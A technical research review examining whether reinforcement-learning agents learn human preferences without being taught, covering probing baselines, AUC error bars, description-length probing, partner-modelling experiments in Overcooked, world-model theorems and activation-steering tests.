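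By 2026 such controls had become routine in research on language models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, presents selectivity as a standard check. *Excess Separability* (2026), which looks for signs that a model saw test questions during training, calls for a random-label task and the strongest possible classifier based on superficial differences between the two sets of questions. In the apple world, the environment predictor has the same role as that classifier, so it must be as strong as possible.

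### Equal effort for every predictor

Better tuning may explain much of the environment predictor's improvement between 2020 and 2021, so every predictor in a comparison should get the same tuning effort.

One fair way to compare them is to copy the structure of the agent's network up to the probed layer, add the same new layers on top, and train everything from random weights on the labelled pictures. The two predictors then have the same size and structure, and differ only in whether they use the agent's training. A network this large may learn badly from 50 examples, so the experimenter should also try smaller ones and report the best.

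The environment predictor should also be trained with standard data augmentation, which produces more training examples from the same labels. Colours carry no information about the human in Wichers's world, so an experimenter could recolour each labelled picture a hundred times and train on all the versions without collecting more labels. Neither study mentions doing this, and it might close part of the gap.

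Any choice made by looking at scores is tuning, including the choice of layer or extraction method. The 2021 gridworld experiment compared three agent-based methods with one baseline, and taking the best of three scores gives the agent-based methods a slight advantage from luck. *Why2Speak* (2026), which probes whether a model is about to intervene or hold back, chooses the layer using only the training data, so the test examples don't affect the choice. It also averages its shuffled-label scores over five random seeds.

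Some probes have almost nothing to tune. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) includes one that averages the activations of the positive and negative examples separately, then scores a new case by its similarity to the two averages. An experimenter could apply this rule unchanged to the agent's activations, an untrained copy's activations and an autoencoder's compressed images. The rule is too crude for raw pixels, but it would prevent more careful tuning for one of the other three inputs from skewing the comparison between them.

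### Scores at different numbers of labels

The predictor that does best with 50 labels may not do best with more or fewer. Whitney and colleagues showed this with MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They trained classifiers on the raw pixels, on the compressed output of an autoencoder, and on the activations of a network that had learned to recognise objects in photographs. The scores below are average penalties, so lower is better.

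| Labels | Photograph network | Raw pixels | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.88 | 1.54 | 0.70 |
| 31,936 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.13 |

With 60 labels the autoencoder looked best and the pixels were far behind. With 31,936 the pixels had overtaken the autoencoder.

Whitney and colleagues also give a theoretical case that fits the basket example well. A label depends on whether the number of 1s in certain positions of a long string is odd or even. One classifier sees the string, and another sees a copy of the label that is wrong with probability α. The noisy copy gives an accuracy of 1 − α from the start and never improves. The string is useless at first, but with enough examples, algebra recovers the rule exactly. A neuron that tracks the human's anger imperfectly is like the noisy copy, so it could easily be the better predictor with 50 labels and the worse one with 5,000.

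For the apple world, the curves might look like this. Only the scores at 50 labels come from Wichers, and the others are invented.

| Labels | Activations | Image, catching up | Image, staying behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 500 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| 5,000 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.82 |

If a predictor trained on the image catches up with one trained on the agent's activations, the agent's contribution is to reduce the number of labels needed. The activation predictor reaches 0.93 with 50 labels, while the image predictor needs between 500 and 5,000, at least ten times as many. The image predictor ends up slightly ahead because the agent's network has discarded some information. A real case of learning by default should show this pattern.

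If the predictor trained on activations still beats the one trained on images after thousands of labels, the result should arouse suspicion. The image contains all the information in the activations, so a good enough classifier ought to find it with that many labels. The experimenter may have given the image predictor too small a network or left out earlier frames. Or the rule may be one that ordinary training can hardly ever discover from labels alone, such as whether the number of baskets across many positions is odd or even. In that case, the same architecture would learn the rule if it started from the agent's weights but not if it started from random ones.

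To turn a curve into a single number, Whitney and colleagues suggest fixing a target and counting the labels each input needs to reach it. With a target penalty of 0.1 on MNIST, the photograph network needed 3,395 labels and the pixels needed 31,936, while the autoencoder had not reached the target by the end of its curve. An advantage of this measure is that its result can be "not enough data", whereas a comparison at 50 labels always produces a winner.

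Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, instead add up the penalties as the training data grows. They imagine Alice sending the labels to Bob, who already has the inputs, in as few bits as possible. She sends the first block in full. Both then train the same classifier on that block and use its predictions to encode the next one in fewer bits. They repeat this for each later block, training on all the blocks sent so far. A label to which the classifier gave probability p takes −log₂ p bits.

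For example, suppose 50 labels are split into blocks of 10, 20 and 20. Encoding the first block takes 10 bits for any input. If the activation predictor gives each later label a probability of 0.9, the other 40 labels need about 6 bits, for a total of 16. If the environment predictor gives each label a probability of 0.6 in the second block and 0.8 in the third, those blocks need about 15 and 6 bits, for a total of 31. A final AUC would measure only how well the two predictors perform at the end, but the total number of bits also reflects how quickly they learned.

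Comparing probes by the number of bits needed to send the labels, instead of by accuracy, can reverse a conclusion. On ELMo's lowest layer, Voita and Titov's probe was more accurate on Hewitt and Liang's random tags (96.3%) than on real parts of speech (93.7%). But the random tags took 302,000 bits to send and the real ones took 173,000, because the probe needed far more data to learn the random tags.

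A simulated world can generate labels automatically, so plotting a full curve of performance against the number of labels takes only computing time. Neither study of the apple world published one. A curve for the 2021 gridworld might have shown that the agent had a clear advantage at 10 labels but almost none at 50.

### Error bars for 0.91 and 0.89

The remaining alternative to the agent's knowledge is chance. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, derived a formula for the standard error of an AUC, which is the typical amount by which it would vary if the experimenter drew new test cases. They wrote for radiologists who compare ways of telling diseased patients from healthy ones, but the formula works for any two classes. With θ for the AUC and n₁ and n₀ for the number of positive and negative cases,

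SE = √( [θ(1 − θ) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − θ²) + (n₀ − 1)(Q₂ − θ²)] / (n₁ · n₀) ).

Q₁ is the probability that two random positive cases both score higher than one random negative case, and Q₂ is the probability that one random positive case scores higher than both of two random negative cases. Hanley and McNeil approximate them by Q₁ = θ / (2 − θ) and Q₂ = 2θ² / (1 + θ).

The AI Safety Camp team used 500 validation examples. Assuming 250 in each class, the gridworld scores give:

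| | Agent's network with new layers | Environment predictor |
|---|---|---|
| θ | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Q₁ | 0.835 | 0.802 |
| Q₂ | 0.867 | 0.838 |
| Standard error | 0.014 | 0.015 |

If the two predictors were tested on separate cases, the standard error of the difference is √(0.014² + 0.015²), or about 0.02, so the gap of 0.02 in a single run is about one standard error. Two equally good predictors would differ by at least that much about a third of the time. An experimenter would need roughly 1,670 cases of each class per predictor, by Hanley and McNeil's method, for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 0.89 and 0.91.

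Testing both predictors on the same cases makes the comparison more precise, because an unusually hard set then lowers both scores. Hanley and McNeil's follow-up, *A method of comparing the areas under receiver operating characteristic curves* (1983), accounts for the resulting correlation between the two AUCs. With a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the difference falls to 0.014, and the gap is still within noise. The gap would reach the usual threshold of about two standard errors only with a correlation of 0.75 or more. The team doesn't report whether it tested both predictors on the same cases.

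Its scores are averages over ten runs, but the team doesn't report how much the scores of single runs varied, so readers can't tell how much the averaging helps. If every run used new training and validation examples, and the AUC varied between runs only because of the validation examples, the standard error of the difference would shrink by √10 to about 0.006, and the gap would be convincing. But with only 50 training examples, a lucky or unlucky selection could easily change the score by several hundredths. If the AUCs of single runs had a standard deviation of 0.04, the difference between two averages of ten would have a standard error of 0.018, and the gap would again be indistinguishable from noise. The gap is convincing only if that standard deviation is below about 0.023.

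The standard error also depends on class balance. If only 25 of the 500 validation examples showed an angry human, the formula gives a standard error as high as 0.04 for a single run. If all ten runs used the same 500 examples, averaging the runs would not reduce the error that comes from the choice of examples.

For a claim about what agents learn by default, the sample size is the number of agents, so training more predictors can't make up for having too few. Ten predictors trained on one agent's activations show only how well that agent's activations work. Another agent, trained in the same world from different random weights, might have learned more or less about the human.

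### A checklist for a claimed result

The checks below apply to any claim that an agent has learned a preference by default, when the evidence is that its activations predict the preference well. The right-hand columns show what the two studies from 2020 and 2021 reported.

| Check | Wichers | AI Safety Camp team |
|---|---|---|
| Does the environment predictor see everything the agent saw? | Apparently, one image each | Not reported |
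| Did every predictor get the same tuning and a suitable network? | Same search for each, different kinds of network | 60 tuning runs in Doom, not reported for the gridworld |
| Does the trained agent beat an untrained copy? | Not tested | Not tested |
| Does it beat a no-stake agent? | Yes, though the cases may differ | Not tested |
| Does the predictor beat one trained on labels shuffled among states with equal apple counts? | Not tested | Not tested |
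| Are there scores for several numbers of labels? | Only 50 | Only 50 |
| How many cases of each class, and of each kind of negative case, were there? | Not reported | Not reported |
| Is the gap large compared with the spread between runs? | Spread not reported, but the gap is 0.13 | Spread not reported, and the gap is 0.02 at most |
| How many separately trained agents were there? | Four | Not reported |

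## Checking that the stake is what makes the agent learn

Most of those checks test whether an agent has learned a preference, but not why. Wichers argued that the reason is extra reward. To test this, an experimenter can train agents in worlds that differ only in whether knowing about the other party increases the agent's reward, and then compare what a probe can recover from each agent.

### Changing the stake and nothing else

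Wichers made one such comparison with the no-stake agent, whose reward did not fall when the human took apples. An experimenter could also take away the agent's means of acting on the knowledge, for example by removing the fence, or give every human the same limit so that the agent has nothing to find out. Each of these changes also alters the agent's habits, so the experimenter should run every trained network on the same recorded episodes.

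Several levels of stake make a stronger test than two. In the example with the hat, the stake (the reward an agent gains by taking the preference into account) rises and then falls as the fence becomes more expensive to run:

| Running cost per step | 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stake | 0 | 1 | 1.6 | 1 | 0 |

If the stake drives the learning, the human's limit should be easiest to read from agents trained at a running cost of 0.8, and harder to read from those trained at 0 or 4. If raising the fence's running cost merely made agents track the human more closely, the limit would keep getting easier to read as the cost rose. Nobody appears to have published a curve showing how easily a preference can be read from agents trained at different costs.

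### Partners of varying speed

Mon-Williams and colleagues ran a comparison of this kind in Overcooked-AI, a game in which two characters share a kitchen, put ingredients in a pot and serve the soup. Both characters receive the same reward, which depends on how much soup they serve. The agent controls one character, and a fixed program controls its partner.

Each partner has to wait between actions, with one waiting time for preparing ingredients and another for serving. In training, the researchers drew both at random from 1, 2, 3, 4, 7 and 9 steps. The agent had an extra action that set which task the partner worked on. If the partner is quick at preparing ingredients but slow at serving, the agent does best to keep it preparing ingredients and serve the soup itself.

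The agent couldn't see these waiting times and had to infer them from what happened in the kitchen. It was a recurrent network, which combines each new observation with a memory of 128 numbers carried over from the previous step. For the first third of training, the agent also got small rewards for useful steps, such as putting onions in the pot. After that, only delivered soup earned a reward. Training never included questions about the agent's partner.

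The researchers trained two other kinds of recurrent agent for comparison. A single-partner agent always worked with the same partner, so it never encountered a difference in speed. A non-influential agent met the full range of partners but couldn't direct them.

All the agents then played with 46 partners in five kitchen layouts, from 20 random starts per combination. The researchers trained linear probes to predict the partner's speed at each task from the agent's memory, averaged from the start of the episode up to a given step. For each partner, they used 16 of the starts for training and the other four for testing.

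At the first step, the probes did no better than probes trained on random numbers, as they should, because the partner had not yet done anything. As the episode went on, they became more accurate for every kind of agent, but not equally so:

| Agent | Partners in training | Could it direct them? | Accuracy of the probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full version | Many | Yes | Highest |
| Single-partner | One | Yes | In between |
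| Non-influential | Many | No | Lowest |

The agent's memory therefore revealed most about the partner when partners varied *and* the agent could decide what they worked on.

The agents' behaviour fits this result. The full version was better than the single-partner agent at giving partners the task they were faster at, and it delivered more soup. In another experiment, the researchers trained agents with partners that sometimes changed during an episode. Then, 300 steps into 600-step test episodes, they replaced a partner who was fast at preparing ingredients with one who was fast at serving. The agents moved the new partner to serving, and soup production recovered. The agents' memories came to resemble those from episodes in which the partner had been fast at serving from the start.

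The stake also depended on how fast the agent was. Mon-Williams and colleagues gave their agents a waiting time of 2 steps because faster agents settled on a policy that ignored the partner, while slower ones struggled to learn any good policy. A fast agent can presumably do most of the cooking itself and gains little from knowing what its partner is good at. A test with several levels of stake would measure this kind of effect, but the researchers published no probe scores for the faster agents.

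### What else could explain the cooking result

The agent that couldn't direct its partner could still benefit from knowing the partner's speed, because it could do more of the work itself when the partner was slow. The experiment therefore compares a large stake with a smaller one of unknown size.

The order of the two lower scores is harder to explain. The single-partner agent had no reason in training to tell partners apart, yet its memory revealed more about them than the memory of the non-influential agent, which had met many partners. The gap may come from the test episodes. An agent that gives orders can try its partner at both tasks. For the non-influential agent, the researchers switched the partner's task halfway through, apparently in each episode, so the agent would have had no direct evidence about one of the two speeds until then. Running all the networks on the same recorded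 episodes would have removed this difference in evidence.

The agent's own orders may also have helped the probes. A good agent usually assigns the partner to its faster task, and the agent's memory may record that order. A probe could then predict the partner's faster task from the order alone. The agent must still have learned which task that is to give the right order, but the probe would be detecting the agent's plan rather than a separate record of the partner's abilities.

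Mon-Williams and colleagues trained only five agents for each layout and kept the one with the highest reward, which probably favoured agents that tracked their partners well. The published scores don't show how much the discarded agents had learned about their partners.

### Agents that cannot see their partner

Mon-Williams and colleagues also trained "blind" agents, which perceived only their own position, their orientation and what they were holding. The partner's task was to prepare ingredients, and partners varied in how often they acted randomly. In the test, six new partners acted randomly 0%, 5%, 10%, 90%, 95% or 100% of the time.

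| Blind agent | Soups per episode |
|---|---|
| Recurrent, trained with many partners | 9.43 |
| Recurrent, trained with one partner | 5.8 |
| No memory | 1.08 |

The researchers describe this as partner modelling, but they report no probe of the blind agents' memories. The soup counts show that memory and varied training help, but not that the agent represents its partner's skill. It might have learned a routine that works tolerably with any partner, such as going to the pot and adding onions itself whenever no soup is ready. A probe could help distinguish these possibilities, especially if it detected the partner's skill before the agent changed its behaviour.

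### Ability is not preference

The hidden trait in all these cooking experiments is ability, not preference, and the partner never wants anything that conflicts with what the agent wants. The results show that an agent can learn another character's hidden trait without being taught it, and that it learns more when it can use the knowledge. Wichers's argument relies on the same mechanism, but the experiments don't show that it also works for preferences.

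An experimenter could adapt the game by making all partners equally fast and having some, who dislike serving, stand idle whenever they are told to serve. An agent rewarded only for soup would probably learn which partners don't serve, but it would have no reason to distinguish those who won't from those who can't. The game would need to make that difference matter, for example by letting the agent offer its partner a break in return for serving, which would persuade an unwilling partner but not an incapable one.

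### Hidden cards that a probe could not recover

A stake may not be enough to make a hidden fact readable. *SkyNet* (Haile, 2026) trained agents to play Skyjo, a card game in which each player has twelve cards, most of them face-down at first, and tries to finish with the lowest total. A player ends the round once all their remaining cards are face-up, but their score doubles if it isn't the lowest. Players therefore benefit from judging how much the opponent's hidden cards are worth.

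Haile's ordinary agent used MuZero, a method in which the agent learns its own model of the game and plans with it. Haile trained linear probes on the agent's internal states at 44,179 decisions from 150 games. The probes predicted the number of face-down cards well, with an R² (the share of variation explained) of 0.75. But they predicted the total value of those cards no better than always guessing the average would (R² of zero or below), for both the opponent's cards and the agent's own.

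Another version of the agent was also trained to predict the winner and the final ranking, and was told which player's prospects it was judging. Probes of this version reached an R² of 0.168 for the opponent's hidden cards and 0.076 for the agent's own, but only past the point where the network adds the player's identity. This version won 75.3% of 1,000 games against the ordinary version at the same stage of training. Haile did not train versions with only the prediction tasks or only the player's identity, so it is unclear which change was responsible for these results.

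The result is weak evidence against learning by default. In Skyjo neither player has seen the face-down cards, so the opponent's behaviour can't reveal them the way a person's behaviour can reveal a preference. The probes may also have been unreliable. The average card in the deck is worth about 5 points, so a player with eight face-down cards usually has a higher hidden total than a player with two. A probe that can recover the number of face-down cards should therefore be able to estimate their total, but the ordinary agent's probes did not estimate it even roughly. One possible reason is that decisions from the same game often involve the same hidden cards, which would leave the probes with far fewer than 44,179 independent examples.

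### Goals learned without any reward

The stake isn't necessary if a network can learn what others want without any reward. In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) trained networks to predict the actions of agents that visited coloured locations in a particular order. The training data contained the agents' observations and actions, but no rewards or information about where they were heading.

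In a gridworld, linear probes could recover an agent's current subgoal, meaning the coloured locations it was trying to reach next, from a network's activations. The probes assigned higher probability to the right subgoal as the network processed more of the agent's behaviour. They worked best from about the fourth of the network's six layers onwards.

Kobayashi and colleagues also trained a separate linear adjustment for each subgoal, which they applied to the network's activations. Switching these adjustments on in the right order made the network carry out a task. The success rate was high even for longer sequences of subgoals, in orders that had not occurred in training. The method also worked in a second environment, where the network controlled the joints of a simulated four-legged robot.

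A subgoal is much closer to a preference than cooking speed is, and the network learned it without any reward. This supports Wentworth's view that prediction can be enough. However, knowing where an agent is heading makes its next step easier to predict, so learning the subgoal reduced the network's training error. Both this result and the cooking result would follow if networks learned about others whenever doing so improved performance on their training objective, whether reward or accuracy.

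To test this in the apple world, an experimenter could also train the no-stake agent to predict the next few frames. If the human's anger then became as easy to read from this agent as from the ordinary one, reward would not be necessary. If it stayed as hard to read as before, that would favour Wichers's explanation, provided the agent had learned to predict the human's actions well.

### What an agent must have learned if it does well

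Experiments show what particular agents happened to learn. A few theorems establish what an agent *must* have learned if it performs well enough.

Richens and Everitt consider an agent that makes one decision, which can't influence the parts of the environment that affect its reward. An experimenter may change the environment, for example by fixing the value of a variable or shifting it by a set amount, or may choose at random between several such changes. The agent knows which changes are possible and how likely each is. If the best policy is not the same in every version of the environment, and the agent chooses optimally under every mixture of changes, then for almost all decision problems of this kind, its choices determine a full causal model of everything that affects its reward. The model includes which variables influence which others, and with what probabilities.

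A small example shows how choices can reveal probabilities. Suppose a human visits an orchard with probability p and takes 5 points from the agent unless it has put up a fence, which costs 1 point. The agent has to decide before the visit and can't influence it. The experimenter leaves the world alone with probability q and otherwise prevents the visit. The agent knows q, and it should put up the fence if

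5 · q · p > 1.

If an optimal agent starts putting up the fence when q reaches 0.5, then p must be 1 / (5 × 0.5) = 0.4. An experimenter who didn't know how often the human visits could find out by watching the agent.

Richens and Everitt also prove an approximate version for imperfect agents. If the agent's average reward is always within δ of the best possible, the error in the recovered model grows in proportion to δ for small δ, though the model may lack weak causal links. In the orchard, an agent that may lose up to 0.1 points through poor choices could switch at q = 0.5 for any p between 0.36 and 0.44.

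The later theorem by Richens and colleagues shows that transition probabilities can be recovered from an agent's choices when its actions change the environment. The environment must have a finite number of states, at least two actions and constant transition probabilities, and every state must be reachable from every other. The agent must see the complete state, receive a goal as an input and choose its actions without randomness. Its success rate must be within a fixed factor of the best possible on *every* goal of up to n steps.

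The proof makes the agent bet on what will happen. Suppose picking one more apple in a certain state makes the human angry with probability 0.7. The agent gets a goal that it can meet in either of two ways, both of which require picking the apple in that state 20 times. In one, the human must get angry at most r times, and in the other, more than r times. The agent's first action commits it to one of these. If r is small, a perfect agent bets on "more than r". It switches to "at most r" when r reaches 14, the median number of angry reactions, and dividing 14 by 20 gives the probability of 0.7.

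Richens and colleagues also proved that short-sighted agents don't need such a model. An agent that cares only about the next apple picks it, whatever the owner will do later.

### If the human is part of the environment

In these theorems, a human's reactions are transitions like any others, so an agent that meets the conditions must have learned how likely the human is to become angry in each state. If the state includes the human's limit, the agent must have learned that picking a fourth apple angers a human whose limit is 4 but not one whose limit is 8. Anyone who recovered the agent's model could work out the preference function from it.

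However, the theorems guarantee at most that the agent learns the part of a preference that shows in the human's actions. The agent doesn't have to learn that the human dislikes bruised apples if the human never inspects the apples or otherwise acts on that dislike. It also doesn't have to distinguish a human who wants the apples from one who resents the agent having them, if both take the same apples at the same moments.

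They also guarantee little when the knowledge makes little difference. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, analyses an agent that bets on one of two outcomes, one with probability ½ + m and the other with probability ½ − m. If it makes the worse bet a fraction w of the time, its relative loss compared with an agent that always makes the better bet is

δ = w · 4m / (1 + 2m).

Suppose the loss is at most 5%. With m = 0.3, the agent can make the worse bet no more than about 7% of the time, so it must have learned which outcome is likelier. With m = 0.02, it could make the worse bet 65% of the time, so we can't tell from the small loss whether it has learned this. Here m plays much the same role as the stake.

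Nayebi's theorems require a small loss only on average over a set of goals. They also cover agents that choose at random or can't see the full state, which matters if the human's hat is visible only at the first step. An agent that rarely loses must remember the hat if its goals include bets on whether the next apple will anger the human, but it can forget the hat if none of its goals depends on it. As Nayebi notes, no theorem of this kind can guarantee that an agent distinguishes between states if none of its goals depends on the difference.

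How the goals are phrased matters too. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) also extends the theorem to agents with a restricted view. If a goal concerns the true state, such as whether the human is angry, a good enough agent must know the relevant probabilities even if it can never see the human. But if goals concern only what the agent observes, it can be optimal without knowing the underlying world. For example, an agent that only has to avoid *seeing* an angry human might succeed by looking away.

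### Why the apple agent falls outside the theorems

The agent in the apple gridworld has only one goal, to maximise its reward. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* explains why this matters.

This 2026 paper points out that in the theorems it reviews, the agent receives its task or a description of the changed environment as an input, and the experimenter recovers the model by varying that input. The apple agent has no such input. It follows a single policy, and many different humans could make the same policy optimal. For example, if the best plan is always to raise the fence at 3 apples, the agent's choices don't reveal the human's limit or how often each limit occurs.

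The gridworld also breaks other conditions. The theorem of Richens and colleagues requires every state to be reachable from every other, but if the human's limit stays the same throughout an episode, the agent can't get from a state with a limit of 4 to one with a limit of 8. The theorem also requires the agent to see the complete state, which it can't do if the limit is hidden. The theorem of Richens and Everitt doesn't cover apple-picking either. They expected their result to extend to such tasks, and *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* credits Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) with an extension to sequences of decisions. But this extension would still require an agent that copes with many changes to its environment.

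An agent that doesn't meet these conditions may still learn the preference, because the theorems show only that the conditions are sufficient to guarantee a model, not that they are necessary for one to form. Richens and colleagues tested this in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about these agents. The researchers could still recover the transition probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals. But these agents pursued many goals, so the experiment provides little evidence about an agent with only one.

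An experimenter could bring the apple world closer to the theorem by displaying the human's limit, letting it change during an episode and giving the agent varied instructions. One instruction might be to collect six apples without angering the human, and another to anger the human twice and then return to the tree. An agent that carried out nearly all such instructions well would have to know how each kind of human reacts.

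Even then, the theorem would guarantee only that the agent's *policy* encodes the human's reactions, and an experimenter might need a great many test goals to recover them. The theorem would not guarantee that a linear probe trained on 50 labels could find them in the activations. Richens and colleagues also caution that their proof does not show that the agent uses the model, for example to plan.

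## Checking whether the agent uses the preference, and what it pursues

A probe can read a preference from an agent's activations even if the preference doesn't affect what the agent does. Suppose one unit in the apple agent's last hidden layer switches from 0 to 1 when the human gets angry, and its weight is −2 in all three Q-values, the agent's reward estimates for its three actions. Anger then lowers every Q-value by 2 and leaves their order unchanged. A classifier that reads this unit would have an AUC of 1, but the agent would make the same choices without it, including when to raise the fence. The unit would still make the agent's reward estimates more accurate, because an angry human is bad for the agent whatever it does next.

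To find out whether a representation affects behaviour, an experimenter has to change it and watch what the agent does.

### How the Sokoban experiment worked

Thomas Bush and colleagues did this in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent plays Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes four boxes around a walled grid until each is on a target. A careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. They tested whether an agent trained only on reward had learned to plan its route, but their procedure works equally well for a preference.

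The agent's network has three layers, each with 32 activations for every square of the 8 × 8 grid. Bush and colleagues guessed that a plan would consist of two facts about each square: the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each fact is one of four directions or "never". They recorded 3,000 episodes and trained linear probes to predict from the activations what the agent later did. A probe that reads one square has only 160 parameters, 32 for each of the five possible answers, so it has little capacity to work out a plan by itself.

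Probes that read the raw observation did far worse, but they are a weak baseline, since a linear classifier that sees only a square and its neighbours can't work out a route across the board. The comparison shows that the network computes something about the agent's future route, but not that the agent follows it.

For that, the researchers reused the probes. For each answer k, a probe has a vector w_k of 32 numbers, and it favours k when the activations point in that direction. Adding the vector to a square's activations g,

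g′ = g + w_k,

makes the network represent the square more like those for which k was the right answer.

Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one, where the agent normally takes the short one. They added the "never" vector to squares on the short route, and a direction vector at the start of the long one. In some levels the route was the agent's own, and in others it was the path along which the agent pushed a box. The intervention succeeded only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. This is a demanding test, because an agent that the extra numbers had merely confused would probably not solve the level at all. As a control, the researchers added random vectors of similar length. The success rates, over 200 levels of each type, were:

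| Layer | Agent's route, probe vectors | Agent's route, random vectors | Box's route, probe vectors | Box's route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The probe vectors worked much better than the random ones, so the agent uses these representations to choose its route. But the random vectors often worked too, and their success varied widely from set to set. For the agent's route, the standard deviation across the five sets was more than 30 percentage points in every layer, so a control using only one set could easily have been misleading.

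The table also shows that a representation can be easy to read without having much influence. The probes were about equally accurate in all three layers, but the success rate for the box's route rose from 56% in the first layer to 81% in the third.

The researchers also examined copies of the agent saved during the first 50 million steps of training. Copies whose plans the probes could read better also solved more extra levels when given five steps to "think" before moving. In the apple world, an experimenter could similarly check whether the human's anger becomes readable at the point in training when the agent starts to time its fence well.

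### Pushing the apple agent towards "angry"

Neither Wichers nor the AI Safety Camp team reports changing the agent's activations to see how it would behave. To do so, an experimenter would save a state in which the human is calm and it is too early to raise the fence, run two copies with the same random numbers, and add the vector for "the human is angry" to the agent's activations at every step in one copy. If the agent uses its representation of the human's mood, it should go to the fence button and press it in that copy, even though nothing on the screen has changed.

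Wichers read the last hidden layer, which would be a poor place for this test. The Q-values are weighted sums of that layer, so adding a fixed vector changes each of them by a fixed amount, whatever the state. But the right response to anger depends on the state, because the buttons change places between episodes. In the invented example below, the agent stands on the apple button and the push adds 0.5 to "move left" and 0.1 to "move right":

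| Situation | Move left | Move right | Pick an apple | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fence button on the left, no push | 7.8 | 7.2 | 8.0 | Picks an apple |
| Fence button on the left, push | 8.3 | 7.3 | 8.0 | Goes to the fence |
| Fence button on the right, no push | 7.2 | 7.8 | 8.0 | Picks an apple |
| Fence button on the right, push | 7.7 | 7.9 | 8.0 | Picks an apple |
| Fence button on the right, double push | 8.2 | 8.0 | 8.0 | Walks away from the fence |

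An agent that responds properly to anger has to combine it with the position of the buttons before the last layer. The experimenter should therefore add the anger vector to an earlier layer, so that the rest of the network can combine the two. If the vector represents anger, the agent should go toward the fence button, whether it is on the left or the right, and click when it is already standing on it. A vector that just means "go left" or "click" would not produce this pattern.

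The push also has to be a realistic size. If calm states average −1 along the probe's direction and angry ones average 2, adding 3 turns a typical calm state into a typical angry one. Adding 30 would produce activations the network has never produced itself, so the agent's reaction would reveal little about how it normally works.

The vector may also represent the number of apples, because angry humans usually appear alongside a large pile of them. It might then make the network behave as if there were more apples, and the agent might raise the fence for that reason. If the human's limit varies between episodes, the experimenter can avoid most of this problem by comparing angry and calm states with the same number of apples and using the average difference in their activations as the vector. The experimenter would also need a new label for anger alone, since Wichers's label includes humans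 who have already fled from the fence.

Subtracting the vector is just as informative. Doing so when the human is about to turn angry should make the agent leave the fence off and lose apples.

If the agent raises the fence after most pushes along the anger vector but after few pushes along random vectors, the experimenter can conclude that it uses the information. A failure is harder to interpret. The agent may not use the information. Alternatively, the probe may have found a feature that accompanies anger but that the later layers don't use, while the agent relies on a different feature.

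### Using a preference against the person who has it

Even a perfect result in this test would not show that the agent had adopted the preference, because an electric fence is not what an angry apple owner wants.

The agent's behaviour can show whether it is protecting apples or keeping the human content only if the two goals call for different actions. The experimenter could put the human behind a glass wall, so that it still gets angry but can't take anything. An agent that cares only about apples should then take as many as it can and leave the fence off, while one that pursues the human's contentment should stop at the human's limit.

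An agent might also have learned to avoid angry humans as such, because they always made it lose apples in training, and so might also stop at the limit. To tell the difference, the experimenter could let the human get angry and then offer the agent two new buttons, one that returns an apple and one that hides the human from view. Returning the apple satisfies the human, while hiding the human only removes the unpleasant sight.

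The agent has never trained with a glass wall or these buttons, so a few choices could be accidents. It takes many choices to show whether the agent is pursuing a consistent goal.

### Measuring what an agent pursues

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, developed a way to measure this. They trained agents to walk through small mazes to an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. Reaching it earned 1 point, and every other step subtracted 0.1. Three colours and four shapes made 12 possible goals. They trained twelve agents on one goal each, then trained copies of each agent on a second goal, one of eight red or black objects. This gave another 96 agents, for a total of 108.

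The researchers then put each agent in mazes with two objects and no longer rewarded it for either one in particular. The 24 objects, which included one colour and two shapes that no agent had seen in training, made 276 possible pairs. Each agent played 100 episodes with each pair, and they counted how often it reached each object first.

To test whether these choices were consistent, they gave each object a score for each agent. The probability that the agent chooses A over B depends only on the difference between their scores:

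P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)).

If A scores 1 point more than B, the agent should choose A over B 73% of the time. If B scores 1.5 points more than C, it should choose B over C 82% of the time. A then scores 2.5 points more than C, so the agent should choose A over C 92% of the time. An agent without consistent goals would violate this prediction.

The researchers fitted the scores on three quarters of the pairs and tested them on the rest. For 89.7% of the remaining pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often. If the agents had walked to whichever object was closer, the scores would have predicted their choices little better than chance. Training had not required the agents to be consistent about objects they had never had to choose between.

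Shape usually mattered more than colour, but the scores also depended on the agents' training history. Agents that had trained on two goals in sequence still favoured features of the first, even if the second didn't share them. When the two goals shared a feature, the agents valued that feature more, and the second goal's new feature much less, than they otherwise would have. Training on the same two goals in the opposite order could produce quite different preferences.

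In the apple world, an experimenter could offer the agent a choice between two trees, each with a human behind glass. The trees would have 2, 4, 6 or 8 apples, and the humans would be content, angry or already scared away. That makes 12 kinds of tree and 66 pairs. The experimenter could then compare the average score of trees with a content human to that of trees with an angry one. The difference would show how much the human's mood matters to the agent when the mood can't affect the number of apples.

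This measures what an agent tends to approach, which is a weak sense of "pursue". An agent could score high for content humans because it still avoids angry ones, much as Brown and Young's agents kept favouring their first goal after training stopped rewarding it. The experiment would still need the buttons for returning an apple and hiding the human to distinguish seeking content humans from avoiding angry ones.

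### Making the predictor the reward

Wichers plans to turn the extracted preference into a reward, which doesn't require the agent to adopt the preference by itself. Wichers states in the abstract that the classifier can serve as a reward function and make an agent more beneficial for humans, but leaves testing this to future work and relies on earlier evidence that a learned model of human preferences can work as a reward.

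In the apple world, the procedure would go roughly as follows:

1. Train an agent to collect apples.
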